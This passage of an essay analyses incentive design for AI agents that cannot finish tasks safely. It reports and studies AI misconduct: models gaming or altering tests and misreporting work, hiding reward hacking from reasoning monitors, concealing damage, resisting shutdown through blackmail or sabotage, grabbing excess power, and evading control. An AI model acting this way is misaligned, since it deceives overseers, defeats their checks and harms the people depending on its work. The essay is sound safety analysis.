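Reviewers also have to check that a stop is honest, since an agent could collect the credit by calling an easy task impossible. But checking too harshly brings the danger back. If reviewers wrongly reject a third of honest stops, an honest stop is worth about 0.47 on average, so an agent that needs 5 units would do better with one fast round, which is worth 0.6.

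A more serious objection is that the agent may quit too early. If each round of work again uses computing time worth 0.1, completing a 4-unit task safely is worth only 0.6, so the agent would take the 0.7 at once and abandon a task it could certainly have finished safely.

Designers should keep the credit available until the end, because an agent that can claim it only before starting may do better not to try. Take the version of the task in which the agent needs 5 units, a quarter of safe rounds yield 2 units, and working safely throughout passes 68% of the time. Ignoring the computing used, an agent that can claim the credit only before it starts should stop immediately, because the credit is worth 0.7 and trying is worth 0.68. If it can still claim the credit after an honest failure, trying is worth 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.7, or about 0.90.

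Rewarding each unit of usable work would also discourage early quitting. In a 4-unit task, each safe unit would earn 0.25 and use only 0.1 of computing time, so the agent would finish. In a 5-unit task, the agent would earn 0.8 for four safe units, and a fast round to finish the last one would add only 0.2 of reward for an expected 0.4 of harm. This works when part of the result is useful by itself. Moving half of a hospital's appointment records may be worse than moving none, because clerks would have to search two systems for every patient.

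### A place to stop and time to spare

Stopping and honestly saying so protects people only if stopping is safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility's staff keep running the grid as before. Even random actions would probably cause only small problems, because the agent would need considerable skill to get any change accepted.

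The hospital's agent has this kind of fallback as long as the old records stay in place. A good design would keep them until somebody has checked the new ones, and would treat destroying the only copy as a harm even if nothing else goes wrong. Otherwise the agent could delete the old records at three in the morning, while it still expects to finish, and discover at seven that it needs them.

A fallback can also become less safe over time. If the utility dismisses the staff who ran the grid, nobody will be in charge when the agent stops, so stopping is no longer as safe as it was when the agent arrived. In some jobs, stopping abruptly was never safe, because a car in the fast lane has to pull over first and a robot holding up a beam has to lower it. Stopping safely takes time and energy, so the agent has to keep some of both in reserve.

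Birds do something similar when they store fat before snow covers their food. Suppose the four-round agent needs 4 units and each safe round has a 10% chance of producing nothing. With four rounds, it finishes safely 66% of the time. A fifth round raises this to 92%, and a sixth to 98%. Two spare rounds therefore cut the share of runs in which the agent has a reason to use the fast method from about 34% to 2%, without changing its objective.

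Spare capacity costs money, much as extra fat makes a bird slower to escape a hawk. An agent that gathers its own reserves may also take too much. In Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment, agents that already had enough power to survive still took more from the grid that supplied hospitals. Having people supply the reserve and fix its size is safer than giving the agent a general goal of being well prepared.

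### Limits and prohibitions

Separate limits for each episode, such as the allowance of 0.1 expected harms, stop an agent from concentrating danger in its hardest tasks. But if the agent can divide an 8-unit job into four one-round tasks of 2 units each, every task fits within its own allowance, and together they produce the same 0.4 expected harms that the limit was meant to prevent. A company that runs a thousand agents has the same problem on a larger scale. Total expected harms should therefore be limited too, and the agent shouldn't control where episodes begin and end.

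Absolute prohibitions are simpler. A rule never to overwrite the only copy of a record applies no matter how late the agent is or how it estimates the danger. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives based on outcomes from those based directly on actions, and a prohibition of this kind is based on actions. They argue that outcome-based objectives would let a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but are also dangerous. Under the conditions they set out, making a fixed outcome-based objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

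This result gives designers a reason not to rely on prices and credits alone as agents become more capable. It concerns an agent that succeeds too well at the wrong objective, which is a different problem from a desperate agent failing at its task. Both problems can occur together when an agent can't finish by permitted means but is skilled enough to find a forbidden one.

A prohibition is useful only if the agent obeys it. The hospital could enforce this one by giving the agent read-only access to the old records. Incentives would then matter much less, although capable agents sometimes get around technical barriers, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

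Prohibitions also can't guide an agent when every available action breaks one. A car whose brakes have failed may have to hit either a parked van or a cyclist. If its rules only forbid collisions, both choices are equally wrong. The designer can rank violations for these cases, but this brings back the trade-off that the prohibition was supposed to remove. A ranking is still better than none, provided it applies only when the agent has no permitted actions left and the agent gains nothing by getting itself into that position.

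### If the agent counts shutdown as its own loss

An agent that expects to earn reward for as long as it keeps running loses that future reward if it is shut down, so asset protection applies to it much as it does to an animal. Suppose breaking a rule adds a 20% chance of shutdown. An agent that expects 10 more units of reward should break the rule only for a gain above 2. A failing agent that expects only 0.5 should break it for any gain above 0.1, and an agent that is certain to be shut down tonight has no such reason to follow the rule.

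A threat of shutdown therefore has the least effect on the agents most likely to be desperate. In de Courson and Nettle's model of theft, harsher punishment failed to deter the most desperate people for the same reason.

The successful agent's caution is less reassuring than it looks, because it protects the agent's own future reward. Suppose the agent has damaged some records, and has a 30% chance of being shut down if it admits this but a 5% chance if it hides the damage. If it has 10 units of future reward at stake, hiding the damage raises its expected reward by 2.5 units. For the agent with only 0.5 units at stake, the gain is about 0.13. So the successful agent has more reason to conceal its mistakes. It also has more to gain from using blackmail or sabotage to prevent shutdown, if it thinks that would work.

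A designer could remove this motive by giving the agent, at shutdown, the reward it could have expected from continuing. The agent would then gain nothing by resisting, but it would also have no reason to keep its off switch working. The amount would depend on an estimate of future reward, which the agent might be able to inflate. However the designer handles shutdown, harm to people needs a separate penalty that doesn't depend on the agent's future.

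Language-model agents may not calculate this way. They differ widely in how they respond to threats to their survival, and some of the difference seems to come from wording. The calculation is still a reason to be wary of trying to make agents careful by making them value their own continuation.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in September 2026, would take the agent's own prospects out of the decision. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the document should guide model development from 2027 onward.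 Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

If the rules forbid the fast method, a four-round agent that followed this code would fail every task that needs more than 4 units. It would behave like the agent with a credit of 0.7, but no one would have to choose a credit or a weight. It would also be less likely to quit early, because the code requires it to fail only when the permitted methods run out, and failing brings it no reward.

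That last feature is also a weakness. If training gives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for an honest failure, it rewards the model for breaking the code whenever it can do so undetected. Strict instructions to stop and explain did not prevent GPT-5 from cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. A model is more likely to follow a requirement to fail honestly if training also rewards honest failure more than cheating.

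The requirement suits the hospital, because its clinics can open late. It is harder to apply to the rescue robot if its rules forbid crossing cracked floors. If the robot can reach its operators, they can authorise the crossing, which fits the code's emphasis on human control. If the radio is dead, obeying the rule leaves the trapped man with a 40% chance instead of 95%. Microsoft could reasonably accept that lower chance, because a model allowed to break rules whenever it judges the need great enough can misjudge the need, and a desperate model seems especially likely to do so.

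Machines, at least, also have to reach a safe state before they shut down. Cutting the power to a robot that is holding up a beam would drop the beam. But a model that decides when it is safe to stop could delay shutdown by claiming that it isn't safe yet, so people should define in advance the safe state and the time allowed for reaching it.

### Watching for pressure without hiding it

Any of these remedies may fail, so developers also need to notice when an agent is under pressure. Anthropic proposes measuring internal patterns linked to desperation or panic and checking the model's output more closely when those patterns spike. Because the same pattern can appear in many situations, monitoring it might catch misconduct that a list of specific bad behaviours would miss.

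The same generality causes false alarms. Anthropic found that the patterns mostly track whichever emotion matters to the current text, rather than a lasting state of the model. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" pattern first became active when the model read an executive's pleading emails, before it wrote anything about its own situation. A monitor might therefore flag an agent for handling a desperate customer's complaint.

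Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' results suggest watching for a rise in the signal within each run instead of setting a fixed alarm level. In 85% of Qwen's cheating runs, the signal was higher just before the cheating than ten to twenty turns earlier. The average signal in those runs diverged from the average in honest failures about five turns before the cheating, which might leave time to step in. But in GPT-OSS, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. In most of the business-task runs where Gemma copied a competitor's work, it did so after at most one rejection, so pressure had little time to build.

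Monitors of this quality also produce more false alarms as misconduct becomes rarer. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of cheating runs and 30% of honest ones. If half of 1,000 runs involve cheating, 400 of the monitor's 550 flags are correct. If only 10 runs involve cheating, the monitor catches 8 of them but also flags 297 honest runs.

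An alarm like that can't justify punishing an agent or shutting it down, but it could still trigger a useful response that takes little effort, such as a second check of the work, an offer of help or a longer deadline. These relieve the pressure by changing the agent's situation.

Developers could instead suppress the signal. Moderate steering against task badness made Qwen cheat less without much effect on its general abilities, but stronger steering left it unable to recognise failed tests. Among the runs that did not cheat, 99% of Qwen's replies to a rejection pointed out the contradictory tests at a steering strength of 0.25, compared with 54% at 0.375 and 10% at 0.5.

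Ordinary tests could easily miss this damage. At the highest strength, Qwen's scores fell by 5.8 percentage points on one mathematics benchmark and 3.7 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and it still solved the fair version of its coding task in all 20 attempts. A model that always reports that it has passed will usually be right on a task it can solve. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore recommend testing such methods on tasks where success depends on detecting failure. An agent that calmly reports a complete transfer when half the records are missing could be as dangerous to the hospital as a desperate one.

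Training can hide the signs of misconduct too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

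If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was decreasing. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking. The run was also small, and no production model came from it.

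Anthropic had similarly warned that training a model not to express desperation might leave the internal pattern in place and teach the model to mask it. Anthropic suggests instead adding more examples of people who stay composed under pressure to the text that models first learn from. This is worth trying, but researchers should judge it by whether models cheat less, since a model can also cheat while its written reasoning stays composed.

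Qwen's task badness fell sharply after it altered the tests, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning could reinforce cheating as a way to relieve pressure if the cheat also earns a reward. Developers can reduce that risk by removing impossible tasks from training, or by keeping them and rewarding the model for reporting that they are impossible. They should be wary of adding the pressure signal to the reward, because a model rewarded for appearing calm could learn to defeat the monitor without becoming any safer. Google's accident is only indirect evidence of this danger, since it involved written reasoning rather than internal signals.
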